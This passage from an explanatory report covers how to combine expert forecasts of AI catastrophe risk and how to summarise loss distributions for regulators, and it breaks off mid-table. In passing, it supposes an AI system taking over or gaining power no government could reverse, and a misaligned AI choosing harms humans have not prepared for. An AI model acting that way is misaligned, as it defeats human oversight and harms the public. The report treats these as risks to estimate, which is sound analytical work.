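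Combining estimates makes little sense if people have answered different questions. In 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various calamities would each cause more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten. Six answered for AI, and their estimates ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI counted, and another assumed they did. Some of the spread may therefore come from different readings of the question, which averaging can't correct.

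Even when the question is clear, it can help to combine people's reasons before combining their conclusions. One of the six put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't. These figures imply an overall risk of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. If the others had broken down their answers in the same way, a reader could see whether they disagreed about how soon superintelligence would come or about how dangerous it would be.

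### Whom to ask

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the experts 62%, but the public gave only 35%. Whether an official thought such an event more likely than not could therefore depend on whether they consulted the public or one of the specialist groups. The experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031.

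The superforecasters gave this event a slightly higher probability than the experts did. But Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, for extreme outcomes, experts in a field often give much higher probabilities than superforecasters. Institutions therefore need to be especially careful about whom they ask to estimate the risk of the worst catastrophes.

Recruitment could have tilted the results of Saeri and colleagues' panel. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of these completed the survey. The rest of the 272 participants came through a public form and professional networks. People worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. The experts also estimated severity only for risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually alarmed. About 120 rated dangerous capabilities, the category given the 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and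 only 34 rated environmental harm.

Adding more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't remove this sort of bias. Reporting each group's estimates separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, at least lets readers see how much the estimates depend on who was asked.

### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, lets people learn from each other before anyone combines their answers. In a Delphi study that began in September 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and to give reasons. The experts could revise their answers in October and again in November. Before each revision, they read the panel's results and other experts' anonymized reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

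Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or famous member to sway the others, and reading the reasons helps people notice that they have misunderstood a question. In experiments on questions with known answers, Delphi groups have mostly come closer to the truth than a plain average of people's first guesses, but nobody can check whether this holds for AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic harm is, and they say the method exposes this disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

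Even if the experts had converged, the reason would have been hard to determine. People may move towards the middle because they have read a good argument, or because they would rather not stand out. The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged was the easiest option. Organisers can help readers tell persuasion from conformity by publishing the answers from every round, along with people's reasons for changing them.

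### Weighting people by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. With 20 questions, about two of the true values should fall outside the expert's ranges. If nine do, the expert is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among the experts who do well on this, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

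The weights can change the combined estimate a lot. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another puts it at 20%, the plain average is 10.5%. If the first expert gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, based on their answers to the test questions, the average drops to 4.8%.

Researchers have tested the method by holding back some of the questions and scoring the weighted panel on them. The weighted panels have usually beaten equally weighted ones. Friedman and Zeckhauser also cite research showing that some people are systematically better than others at political forecasting, so weights can reflect real differences in skill.

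It is hard to find test questions that reveal skill at judging unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what cybercrime losses the FBI would report for 2026, and the median answer was $25bn if AI progress is slow and $31bn if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the actual total, so questions like this can test forecasters, but someone good at extrapolating cybercrime may have no special insight into engineered pathogens or an AI system that escapes control.

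Questions about rare events are a closer match, but an organiser would need a very large number of them to tell forecasters apart. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If the first forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, which would make the second forecaster look better.

### Three averages

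The six Samotsvety estimates for AI were 10, 1, 40, 16, 2 and 35%. They date from 2024 and serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

- The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, which gives 104 ÷ 6 = 17.3%.
- The **median** is the middle estimate when they are in order. With six, it lies halfway between the third and the fourth, here 10% and 16%, which gives 13%.
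- The **geometric mean of odds** uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% has odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying the six odds together and taking the sixth root gives 0.108, which converts back to a probability of 0.108 ÷ 1.108 = 9.7%.

Samotsvety published a figure of 9.7%. The entry for AI labels it a geometric mean of probabilities, but that would be 8.7%. A regulator with a limit of 10% would find the risk too high using the arithmetic mean or the median, but acceptable using the geometric mean of odds.

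The averages also respond differently when one forecaster changes their answer:

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 17.3% | 13% | 9.7% |
| 1% becomes 0.01% | 17.2% | 13% | 4.8% |
| 40% becomes 80% | 24% | 13% | 12.7% |

A single forecaster can easily raise the arithmetic mean by giving a very high estimate, or lower the geometric mean of odds by giving a very low one. If anyone answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think. The median resists both kinds of exaggeration, but it also leaves out the views of a well-informed minority.

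*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when different ways of combining two probabilities are exactly right. The arithmetic mean is right when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one case applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might mean the English city or the American one, and each estimate is correct for one of them. Using the arithmetic mean for AI risk therefore treats the forecasters as holding competing views of the world, one of which is true.

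The geometric mean of odds is right when, for example, two people have separate evidence and each treats it as twice as strong as it is, measured in log odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the method, loosely, as averaging the experts' evidence. It suits forecasters who observe the same world and interpret it with some error.

Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two estimates, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. Both means therefore give the same answer to whether an event is more likely than not. But limits on catastrophic risk are far below 50%, where the two means can easily lead to different decisions.

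The 2026 surveys also use different averages. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic means. A few very high estimates raise a mean more than a median, so this choice could explain some of the gap between the surveys, although their questions differ much more than their averaging methods do.

None of these averages can be higher than the highest estimate, and sometimes the right answer is. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. An analyst who knew both facts should be more worried than either of them. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Tammet and colleagues' formula is to multiply the two odds and divide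 by the starting odds:

0.429 × 0.667 ÷ 0.053 ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%

The 84% would be too high if the imports and the exercises were part of the same bluff. It is safer to brief everyone on all the evidence before asking for estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend.

### Averaging whole distributions

There are two natural ways to average underwriters' loss distributions. Suppose underwriter A thinks an attack is equally likely to cause any loss from zero to $10bn, while underwriter B thinks the range is zero to $100bn, again with every loss equally likely.

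One method averages their probabilities for each size of loss. A gives no chance to a loss above $80bn and B gives it a 20% chance, so the combined chance is 10%. The other method averages their percentiles. A's 99th percentile, the loss with only a 1% chance of being exceeded, is $9.9bn and B's is $99bn, so the average is about $54bn. Doing this for every percentile produces a distribution that stops at $55bn, which excludes the largest losses in B's estimate.

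Both methods give an average loss of $27.5bn, but averaging the probabilities gives a 99th percentile of $98bn, nearly twice that of the other method. An institution that looked only at the average would miss this difference, which matters for any measure of the worst losses.

Averaging percentiles is reasonable if both underwriters are roughly right about the attack and have only misjudged its scale, in opposite directions. If they disagree about what kind of disaster it would be, for example because B expects the attack to spread to other companies, a distribution that stops at $55bn matches neither view. This second kind of disagreement is common for unprecedented catastrophes, so averaging the probabilities is the better default for them. Saeri and colleagues did this by averaging the points that experts gave each level of harm.

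### Which mean should guide action

People who study AI risk disagree about whether to act on an arithmetic or a geometric mean. They disagree most about models that multiply the probabilities of several uncertain steps, such as six conditions that must all hold before an AI system could take over. If each step has a 60% chance, the overall risk is 4.7%. If one step has a 10% chance instead, the risk falls to 0.8%, and raising another step to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%. A Monte Carlo simulation based on the experts' answers will therefore produce many low results and a few very high ones.

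Some conclude from this that the world is probably low-risk, and that the arithmetic mean is misleading because a few very high results raise it. They consider the geometric mean a better summary, and the full distribution better still.

Critics reply that a typical result is a poor guide to a bet. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasts, 0.1% and 50%, whose geometric mean of odds is about 3%. If these were the shares of red marbles in two urns, and nobody knew which urn was in use, the chance of drawing red would be about 25%. An insurer that charged $3 to pay out $100 on a red marble would soon go bankrupt.

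The critics are right that a decision-maker who gives equal credence to two possible levels of risk should act on their arithmetic mean, as Friedman and Zeckhauser's urns illustrate. But that mean may not be best for combining other people's estimates, which may differ simply because of error. One proposal is to pool the experts' answers for each step geometrically, keep the remaining uncertainty as a range, and take the arithmetic mean of the final results.

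The distinction affects even a single person's forecast. One Samotsvety forecaster, probably the one who answered 2%, reported wavering between 0.2% and 20% and suggested taking the geometric average, which is 2%. If they found both figures equally plausible, they should have answered 10.1%, which would have raised the group's geometric mean of odds from 9.7% to 12.5%.

The choice of average matters even more in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 exercise, where the worried group put existential risk at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. Discussion barely moved either group, so they seem to hold conflicting views of the world, which favours the arithmetic mean. But using it treats both groups as equally credible. A regulator that gave the sceptics ten times as much weight would get an arithmetic mean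 of 1.9%.

A mean can hide information that matters to a decision, as those who prefer the full distribution rightly point out. Suppose the overall risk is 10%, and a safeguard halves the risk unless the underlying problem is hopeless. If the risk is 10% in every plausible scenario, the safeguard removes five percentage points. If there is instead a 10% chance that the problem is hopeless and catastrophe is certain, and no risk otherwise, the safeguard removes nothing. Finding out which case is closer to the truth could be more useful than a better estimate of the mean.

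### Agreement and shared sources

A hundred experts who agree seem more convincing than three, but much of their agreement may come from having read the same reports. If every expert's error is equally large on average and a share ρ of its variance comes from causes they all have in common, then n experts are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 120 experts and a share of 30%, this comes to about 3.3. Even an unlimited number of such experts would be worth no more than 3.3.

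Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their average of 21.5%. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the panel at random from its own members and measuring how much the average changes. The interval indicates how much the result depends on which experts took part. A mistake shared by all the experts wouldn't widen it, so a regulator shouldn't read it as the range in which the true risk probably lies.

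Delphi rounds make estimates even less independent, because by the second round everyone has read the same comments. Different panels can also draw on the same sources. Several of the Samotsvety forecasters' comments start from figures on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and another panel that did the same would give only partly independent support.

An organiser can reduce the double counting by collecting everyone's first estimates before discussion and asking what evidence each is based on. If forty experts cite the same trial, the organiser should treat it as one piece of evidence and ask how much each expert would change their estimate if the trial's result turned out to be wrong.

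## Choosing the figures that summarise a loss distribution

A board or a minister can't weigh a whole loss distribution at once, so someone has to reduce it to a few figures. Carpenter and colleagues give this job to the decision-makers, and their own model uses the mean and the variance. Insurers rely more on percentiles. The choice matters because the same change in a risk can multiply one figure by five and leave another unchanged.

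Take an invented example with three kinds of event. The losses include damaged property and lost output but not deaths.

| Event | Frequency per year | Loss | Share of expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long failure of a cloud provider | 0.05 | $20bn | $1bn |
| B: collapse of a power grid | 0.005 | $300bn | $1.5bn |
| C: engineered epidemic | 0.0001 | $20,000bn ($20tn) | $2bn |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no year has more than one event. The annual loss is then zero in 94.49% of years.

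### Mean and spread

The expected annual loss is $4.5bn, calculated by multiplying each event's frequency by its loss and adding the results. This is the natural figure to compare with the yearly cost of a safeguard, and it can be split into each event's contribution. C is the rarest of the three events and contributes the most. But the mean does not show how uneven the losses are.

The variance measures the unevenness:

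variance = average of (annual loss − expected annual loss)²

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about $201bn here, or 45 times the mean. C accounts for nearly 99% of the variance. Insurers use the standard deviation to set prices. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) gives a common formula from catastrophe reinsurance, in which the price of a contract is its expected loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

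A standard deviation is hard to translate into anything that could happen. A $2tn loss once in 100 years would have about the same standard deviation as A, B and C together, but a government would prepare for it quite differently. The variance also counts good surprises as much as bad ones. Martin Weale pointed out in *Uncertain uncertainty*, a 2011 Bank of England speech, that a firm insuring people against a long life worries much more about unexpectedly low death rates, which could stop it from keeping its promises, than about unexpectedly high ones, which raise its profits.

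### The exceedance curve and its percentiles

An exceedance curve plots, for every amount x, the chance that a year's loss is greater than x:

exceedance probability of x = P(annual loss > x)

The return period is 1 divided by this probability. Three points on the curve for the example are:

| Amount | Chance of a larger loss in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 5.51% | 18 years |
| $100bn | 0.51% | 196 years |
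| $1tn | 0.01% | 10,000 years |

The whole curve shows the full loss distribution, though readers may not take all of it in. Return periods are easier to picture than small probabilities, but people often misread them. A loss with a return period of 196 years has about a 23% chance of occurring at least once in the next 50 years. The term also suggests that the risk stays the same for centuries. Frontier AI models change within months, so a "10,000-year event" can only mean one with a 0.01% chance of occurring this year.

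A regulator can instead fix one level of harm in advance and ask only for the chance of exceeding it. The surveys of AI risk work this way, with levels such as the death of 50 people or of a tenth of humanity. The answer is easy to compare with a limit, and the level doesn't have to be in money. However, the answer depends on the level the regulator chooses, and it doesn't reflect how far a loss exceeds that level. The chance of losing more than $1tn would still be 0.01% if C cost $40tn.

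Value at risk reads the curve in the other direction, starting from a probability κ and looking up the loss:

value at risk = smallest x for which P(annual loss > x) ≤ κ

With κ at 1%, this gives a 1-in-100-year loss of $20bn, and with κ at 0.5%, a 1-in-200-year loss of $300bn. Both figures are easy to explain, but neither depends on the size of losses beyond its percentile. The 1-in-200-year loss would be $300bn whether C cost $1tn or destroyed the world economy.

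Value at risk can also jump when a risk consists of a few large events. The chance of a loss above $20bn is 0.51%, just over the 0.5% limit. If B's frequency were 0.0048 instead of 0.005, the chance would be 0.49% and the 1-in-200 loss would fall from $300bn to $20bn. Nobody could estimate B's frequency accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

A regulator that assesses firms separately can also miss their combined risk. Suppose ten AI developers each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a $300bn disaster. Each developer's 1-in-200 loss is zero, so all ten would pass a test based on it. Together they have about a 1% chance per year of causing at least one disaster, and their combined 1-in-200 loss is $300bn.

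### The tail average

The tail average is the mean loss in the worst stated share of years. In the worst 0.5% of years in the example, C takes up 0.01 percentage points and B the other 0.49:

(0.01% × $20,000bn + 0.49% × $300bn) ÷ 0.5% = $694bn

The next table compares the figures when C becomes more frequent or more costly.

| Figure | As given | C ten times as frequent | C twice as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
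| Expected annual loss | $4.5bn | $22.5bn | $6.5bn |
| Standard deviation | $0.2tn | $0.6tn | $0.4tn |
| 1-in-100 loss | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| 1-in-200 loss | $300bn | $300bn | $300bn |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $0.7tn | $4.2tn | $1.1tn |
| Chance of losing more than $1tn | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

An official who watched only the 1-in-200 loss would notice neither change. The tail average changes in both cases, and it doesn't jump when B's frequency changes slightly. When that frequency is 0.0048, the tail average falls from $694bn to $688bn. Swiss insurance supervisors base capital requirements on the average of the worst 1% of years. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has replaced value at risk with a tail average in its rules for banks' trading losses.

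The tail average is harder to check, though. A supervisor can test an estimated 1-in-20 loss by counting how often losses exceed it over a few decades. Nobody can test the tail average this way, because it depends mostly on C. If C's true frequency were 1 in 100,000, the tail average would be $0.3tn, about half the original figure. Despite this uncertainty, the tail average is more useful for unprecedented catastrophes because it reflects the worst event, which the 1-in-20 loss leaves out.

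### Why insurers use a 1-in-200 standard

Bradley describes the standard theory of insurance, in which an insurer maximises its profit while keeping the chance of ruin below a chosen level κ. It therefore holds capital equal to its value at risk. When it considers a new contract, it has to charge at least

expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital required

An insurer that covered only A and B would need $20bn of capital to meet a 1-in-200 standard. Adding C would raise the requirement to $300bn. If capital costs 5% a year, the insurer should charge at least $16bn a year to cover C, of which $2bn is for the expected loss and $14bn is for the extra capital. But if C happened, the $300bn would cover only 1.5% of the claims.

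The European Union uses this standard for insurers. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, sets out Article 101 of the rules, which requires capital equal to the value at risk "subject to a confidence level of 99,5 % over a one-year period". An insurer that holds exactly this much capital should have at most a 1-in-200 chance of running out of money within a year. *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) lets an insurer with an internal model use another measure or period, provided its policyholders get equivalent protection.

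This is a sensible way to regulate an insurer. Supervisors want to know whether it will be able to pay claims, and a single percentile lets them apply the same requirement to firms of every size. A one-year period also makes sense, because an insurer can raise its prices or stop selling a policy at the end of the year. Shareholders can't lose more than their stake, so once the firm is bankrupt, it makes no difference to them whether claims exceed its capital by $1bn or $19tn.

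In the example, damage from C beyond the $300bn makes up 44% of the expected annual loss. If C became ten times as frequent, this share would rise to 88%. Bradley notes that the insurer's threshold is a probability of survival and doesn't depend on the absolute size of the losses. A government has to care about that size because its own citizens suffer the uninsured losses.

The best figure for a government depends on how large the loss is for each taxpayer. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government can largely ignore the riskiness of a public project if it spreads the costs over enough people. A would cost each of some 340 million Americans about $60, and B about $900, so the expected annual loss is a fair summary of A and perhaps of B. C would cost nearly $60,000 each, which is a large loss even when spread across the whole population, and a government needs the tail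 average or the exceedance curve to see it.

The EU standard also covers only "quantifiable risks", so a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate does not increase the required capital, even if the supervisor is worried about it.

### When the tail is heavy

So far, C has cost exactly $20tn. Real epidemics would vary, and a few would be far worse than the rest. Suppose C costs at least $2tn and the chance that it costs more than x is

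($2tn ÷ x)^α

Statisticians call this a power law. A smaller α means that the chance falls more slowly as the loss grows, so the tail is heavier. The average loss is α ÷ (α − 1) times the minimum if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less.

| α | Median cost of C | Average cost of C | Average with a ceiling of $1,000tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $3.6tn | $12tn | $9tn |
| 1.11 | $3.7tn | $20tn | $11tn |
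| 1.05 | $3.9tn | $42tn | $13tn |
| 1 | $4tn | Infinite | $14tn |

The median hardly changes from row to row, but the average rises from $12tn to infinity. Even an analyst with records of twenty such epidemics would be unsure of α by about 0.25 in either direction, and so couldn't tell from the data which row was right. The average of past losses would also be a poor guide, because it would probably be too low for a long time and then jump when a record loss occurred.

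Without a ceiling on losses, the variance is infinite in every row, so a price based on the standard deviation is meaningless. The tail average is infinite whenever the mean is. Exceedance probabilities and percentiles stay finite, which is the best argument for them. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss per event is finite and that the losses have a moment-generating function. No power law without a ceiling has one, so their formulas don't cover the heaviest tails.

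The economist Martin Weitzman drew a striking conclusion from heavy tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Economists usually assume that an extra unit is worth more to people the poorer they are. In one common version, it is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. Suppose the chance of falling to a tenth is 1 in 1,000, the chance of falling to a hundredth is 1 in 10,000, and each further tenfold drop is again a tenth as likely. The contributions to the expected value of the extra unit are then

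100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1, 10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1, 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10, …

Each is ten times the one before, so the sum is infinite.

Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", this can happen even when the underlying risk looks ordinary. People have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and their uncertainty about this spread gives a heavy tail to the distribution they should act on. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to limit how bad the worst outcome can be, and Weitzman's point was that the answer then depends heavily on that limit. He didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention.

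William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution does matter a great deal, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the chance of near-zero consumption has to fall slowly enough. A society with such preferences would sacrifice almost anything to remove an extremely small chance of ruin, which no real society does.

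The last column of the table supports both of them. A ceiling of $1,000tn, roughly eight years of the world's output, brings the average cost down to between $9tn and $14tn in every row, so no row has an infinite average. But the analyst chose the ceiling, and raising it to $10,000tn increases the average in the bottom row from $14tn to $19tn. No data on past epidemics could justify one ceiling over the other. An institution that publishes a mean for a heavy-tailed risk should publish the ceiling with it.

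### Harms without a price

Event C would also kill people. American government agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at about $13m per death avoided, a figure economists derive mainly from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs. If C killed 30 million people, their deaths would add $390tn to its loss and raise its contribution to the expected annual loss from $2bn to $41bn. The value placed on a life would then affect that contribution more than everything the underwriters had estimated.

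That price comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves. It probably does not apply when millions die at once, and rates based on pay also give a lower value to deaths in poor countries. Surveys can unintentionally imply a price per death. The worst category in the survey by Saeri and colleagues starts at 1 million deaths or $100bn in losses, which implies $100,000 per death if the two thresholds are treated as equivalent. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about 50 deaths or $100bn implies $2bn per death.

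Counting deaths avoids the exchange rate but can give very different disasters the same figure. A 1-in-100,000 chance of human extinction and an 8% chance of a disaster that kills a million people both come to about 80,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that killing everyone would be much worse than killing 99% of people, because it would also end the future of humanity. Others give little weight to people who will never exist. Adding deaths from extinction to other deaths gives no weight to that lost future, a disputed choice that readers can't see in the total.

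Harm from the loss of political control has no natural unit. If a small group used AI to seize a state, or an AI system gained power that no government could take back, the harm would depend on how long the loss of control lasted and whether anyone could reverse it. A forecaster can still estimate the chance of a clearly described event of this kind, and the report to the decision-maker can give both the description and the estimate.

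Anyone who decides whether a safeguard is worth its cost has to weigh lives against money. Reporting the two separately postpones that comparison, but it also means the decision-maker has to make it openly, where others can object to it. If an analyst has already combined them into a single total, the decision-maker may never learn what value the analyst gave to a life.

### What happened to the Bank of England's fan charts

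The Bank of England began publishing fan charts in the 1990s to show the public how uncertain its forecasts were. A fan chart shows past values of, say, inflation as a line, which then opens into coloured bands that widen into the future. The bands show how likely inflation is to fall within a given range at each date. If the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee thought inflation was more likely to turn out above the central forecast than below it, it could skew the fan upwards.

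In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), advised it to drop its fan charts, which the public paid little attention to. Bernanke considered it defensible to base the initial width of the fans on the Bank's past forecast errors. But committee members then adjusted the width and skew with little or no basis in data, and he wrote that this conveyed "a false sense of precision". They also adjusted the fan for each variable separately, although a change in the risks to inflation should affect the risks to growth and unemployment as well.

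Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish its record of past errors, describe the main risks in words and add alternative scenarios to its central forecast. A scenario can show what would go wrong, why, and how the committee would respond, but it doesn't show how likely any of this is. King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review* describes mixed feelings about replacing the fan chart with scenarios. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the inflation fan charts had been fairly well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should. The growth fan charts did less well, and a statistical method did better than the charts in some respects, especially in the tails.

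The Bank of England (2024) promised action on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, but it has not dropped the charts. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep them "for now", set their width using only past forecast errors, and describe the balance of risks in words. In April 2026, the Bank responded to the uncertainty of the Iran war by replacing its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026).

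The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November again includes a central projection, with two scenarios beside it. The central projection is for inflation of 4% at the end of 2027, compared with 5.5% in a scenario where energy prices rise sharply again and 3.6% in one where demand weakens. The report also gives illustrative interest rates for each case, so readers can see how the decision might change. It still includes fan charts, without any deliberate skew.

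The Bank's compromise doesn't transfer easily to AI catastrophes. Forecasters of unprecedented events have no record of past errors, so they would have to set the whole width of a fan by judgment, which is the part Bernanke criticised. Fan charts also show little about extremes. The Bank's are meant to cover 90 outcomes in 100 and omit the other ten, and they leave out the errors made during the pandemic. For the annual loss from A, B and C, a band covering 90 years in 100 would be a flat line at zero. An exceedance curve would work better. It would need a logarithmic scale, so that $10bn and $10tn both fit on the page, and a dashed line for the part that rests on imagined events. Marking each scenario on the curve would show the reader both the story and its estimated probability.

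### A page for the decision-maker

A decision-maker could ask for all of this on one page. C's frequency is the weakest estimate in the example, so the page should give the figures for several possible frequencies. The death figures below assume that C would kill 30 million people and B would kill 2,000.

| Figure | C once in 100,000 years | C once in 10,000 years | C once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
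| Expected annual loss | $2.7bn | $4.5bn | $22.5bn |
| Chance of losing more than $10bn in a year | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Chance of losing more than $100bn | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Chance of losing more than $1tn | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $0.3tn | $0.7tn | $4.2tn |
| Expected deaths per year | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance of more than a million deaths | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

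The 1-in-200 loss isn't in the table because it is $300bn in all three columns. An insurer would want to add it.

Below the table, the page should briefly describe each event and the precautions that might stop it. It should also state any ceiling on the losses and list the known dangers that have no estimate. None of the three events involves extinction or a loss of political control, so those two outcomes each need their own line, with a probability if someone has estimated one and "no estimate" otherwise. When the decision is whether to release a particular model, the decision-maker should ask for two versions of the table, one with the release and one without it.

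## Testing whether the figures claim more than is known

The expected annual loss of $4.5bn from a cloud failure, a grid collapse and an engineered epidemic depends heavily on a guess about the epidemic's frequency, though it looks like a measurement. A figure like this can overstate what is known if it has too many digits, its range is too narrow, or it leaves out events that nobody has imagined.

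Arithmetic can give an estimate more digits than the experts' judgments support. If five experts answer 10, 20, 20, 25 and 32%, their mean is 21.4%, although none of them could tell 21% from 22%. Rounding the mean to 20% fixes this. The extra digits do little damage unless a limit lies between 20% and 21.4%, or readers take the decimal point to mean that the risk was measured.

A range becomes too narrow when analysts include only the uncertainty they know how to calculate. For example, they may treat the errors in several multiplied inputs as independent. If four inputs are each probably within a factor of three of the truth and their errors are independent, the product is probably within a factor of nine, but it could be wrong by a factor of 81 if all four err in the same direction. Rounding the result to "about 20%" is still misleading if the evidence is compatible with anything from 2%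 to 60%.

A sum of listed risks leaves out events that nobody has imagined, so a range around a PKRE describes only the uncertainty about the listed events. Commissioning more scenarios lengthens the list but can make people overconfident about what remains. By contrast, Carpenter and colleagues point out, someone who has never speculated might naively assume that the remainder is very large. They add that writers may favour scenarios that resemble familiar ones, or risks that their own community understands. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might prefer harms that humans haven't prepared for, in which case the most likely harms would be those missing from the list.

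### The reactor study of 1975

All three faults appeared in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. The commission's predecessor had started the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. No commercial reactor had ever had a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so the team could not calculate a frequency from past cases. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, quotes an official's doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

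Rasmussen's team divided the reactor into parts, estimated how often each would fail, and combined the results in logic diagrams. Event trees trace what could follow from a single fault, such as a broken pipe, while fault trees work back from an accident to its possible causes. Suppose cooling water can flow through either of two valves, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of jamming shut. If the failures are independent, the chance that both jam is one in a million. But if one jam in ten has a cause that affects both valves, such as a fire or a maintenance mistake, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and overlooking it here would make the estimate about a hundred times too low.

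According to the press release, someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its executive summary, the commission appointed a review group of critics, defenders and newcomers, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt probability in the study they reviewed was too high or too low. But they were "certain that the error bands are understated", though they couldn't say by how much. The study had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made the estimate too high, and its treatment of common-cause failures may have made it too low. The group also wrote that no set of event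 trees and fault trees can be complete, so analysts have to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk. It was not convinced that the study's analysts had shown this for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error.

The executive summary was the part most politicians and members of the public read. The group said it described the report badly and played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty about their probability. The main report was so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check it.

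In January 1979 the commission accepted these findings in *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. Its staff had also searched for past uses of the study and found only a few licensing matters in which it had played a substantial part, and three that needed reconsidering.

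The commission kept the method. Lewis and colleagues had called it sound and wanted the commission to use it more, especially to find out which kinds of accident matter most. Where data were lacking, they advised analysts to map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to put a number on everything. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important risks, and Lewis's group complained that the commission's priorities didn't reflect this. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, coolant escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

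The overall estimate may have been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. A study can therefore overestimate a risk and still overstate how much is known about it. The NRC set up a formal peer review committee for the successor study in 1989, and probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in how the NRC regulates reactors.

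### Checks a decision-maker can run

An official with no training in statistics can find many of these faults by asking the right questions. A good start is to have the analyst change each input tenfold in both directions. For the three invented events, the expected annual loss becomes:

| Frequency changed | Ten times lower | As given | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
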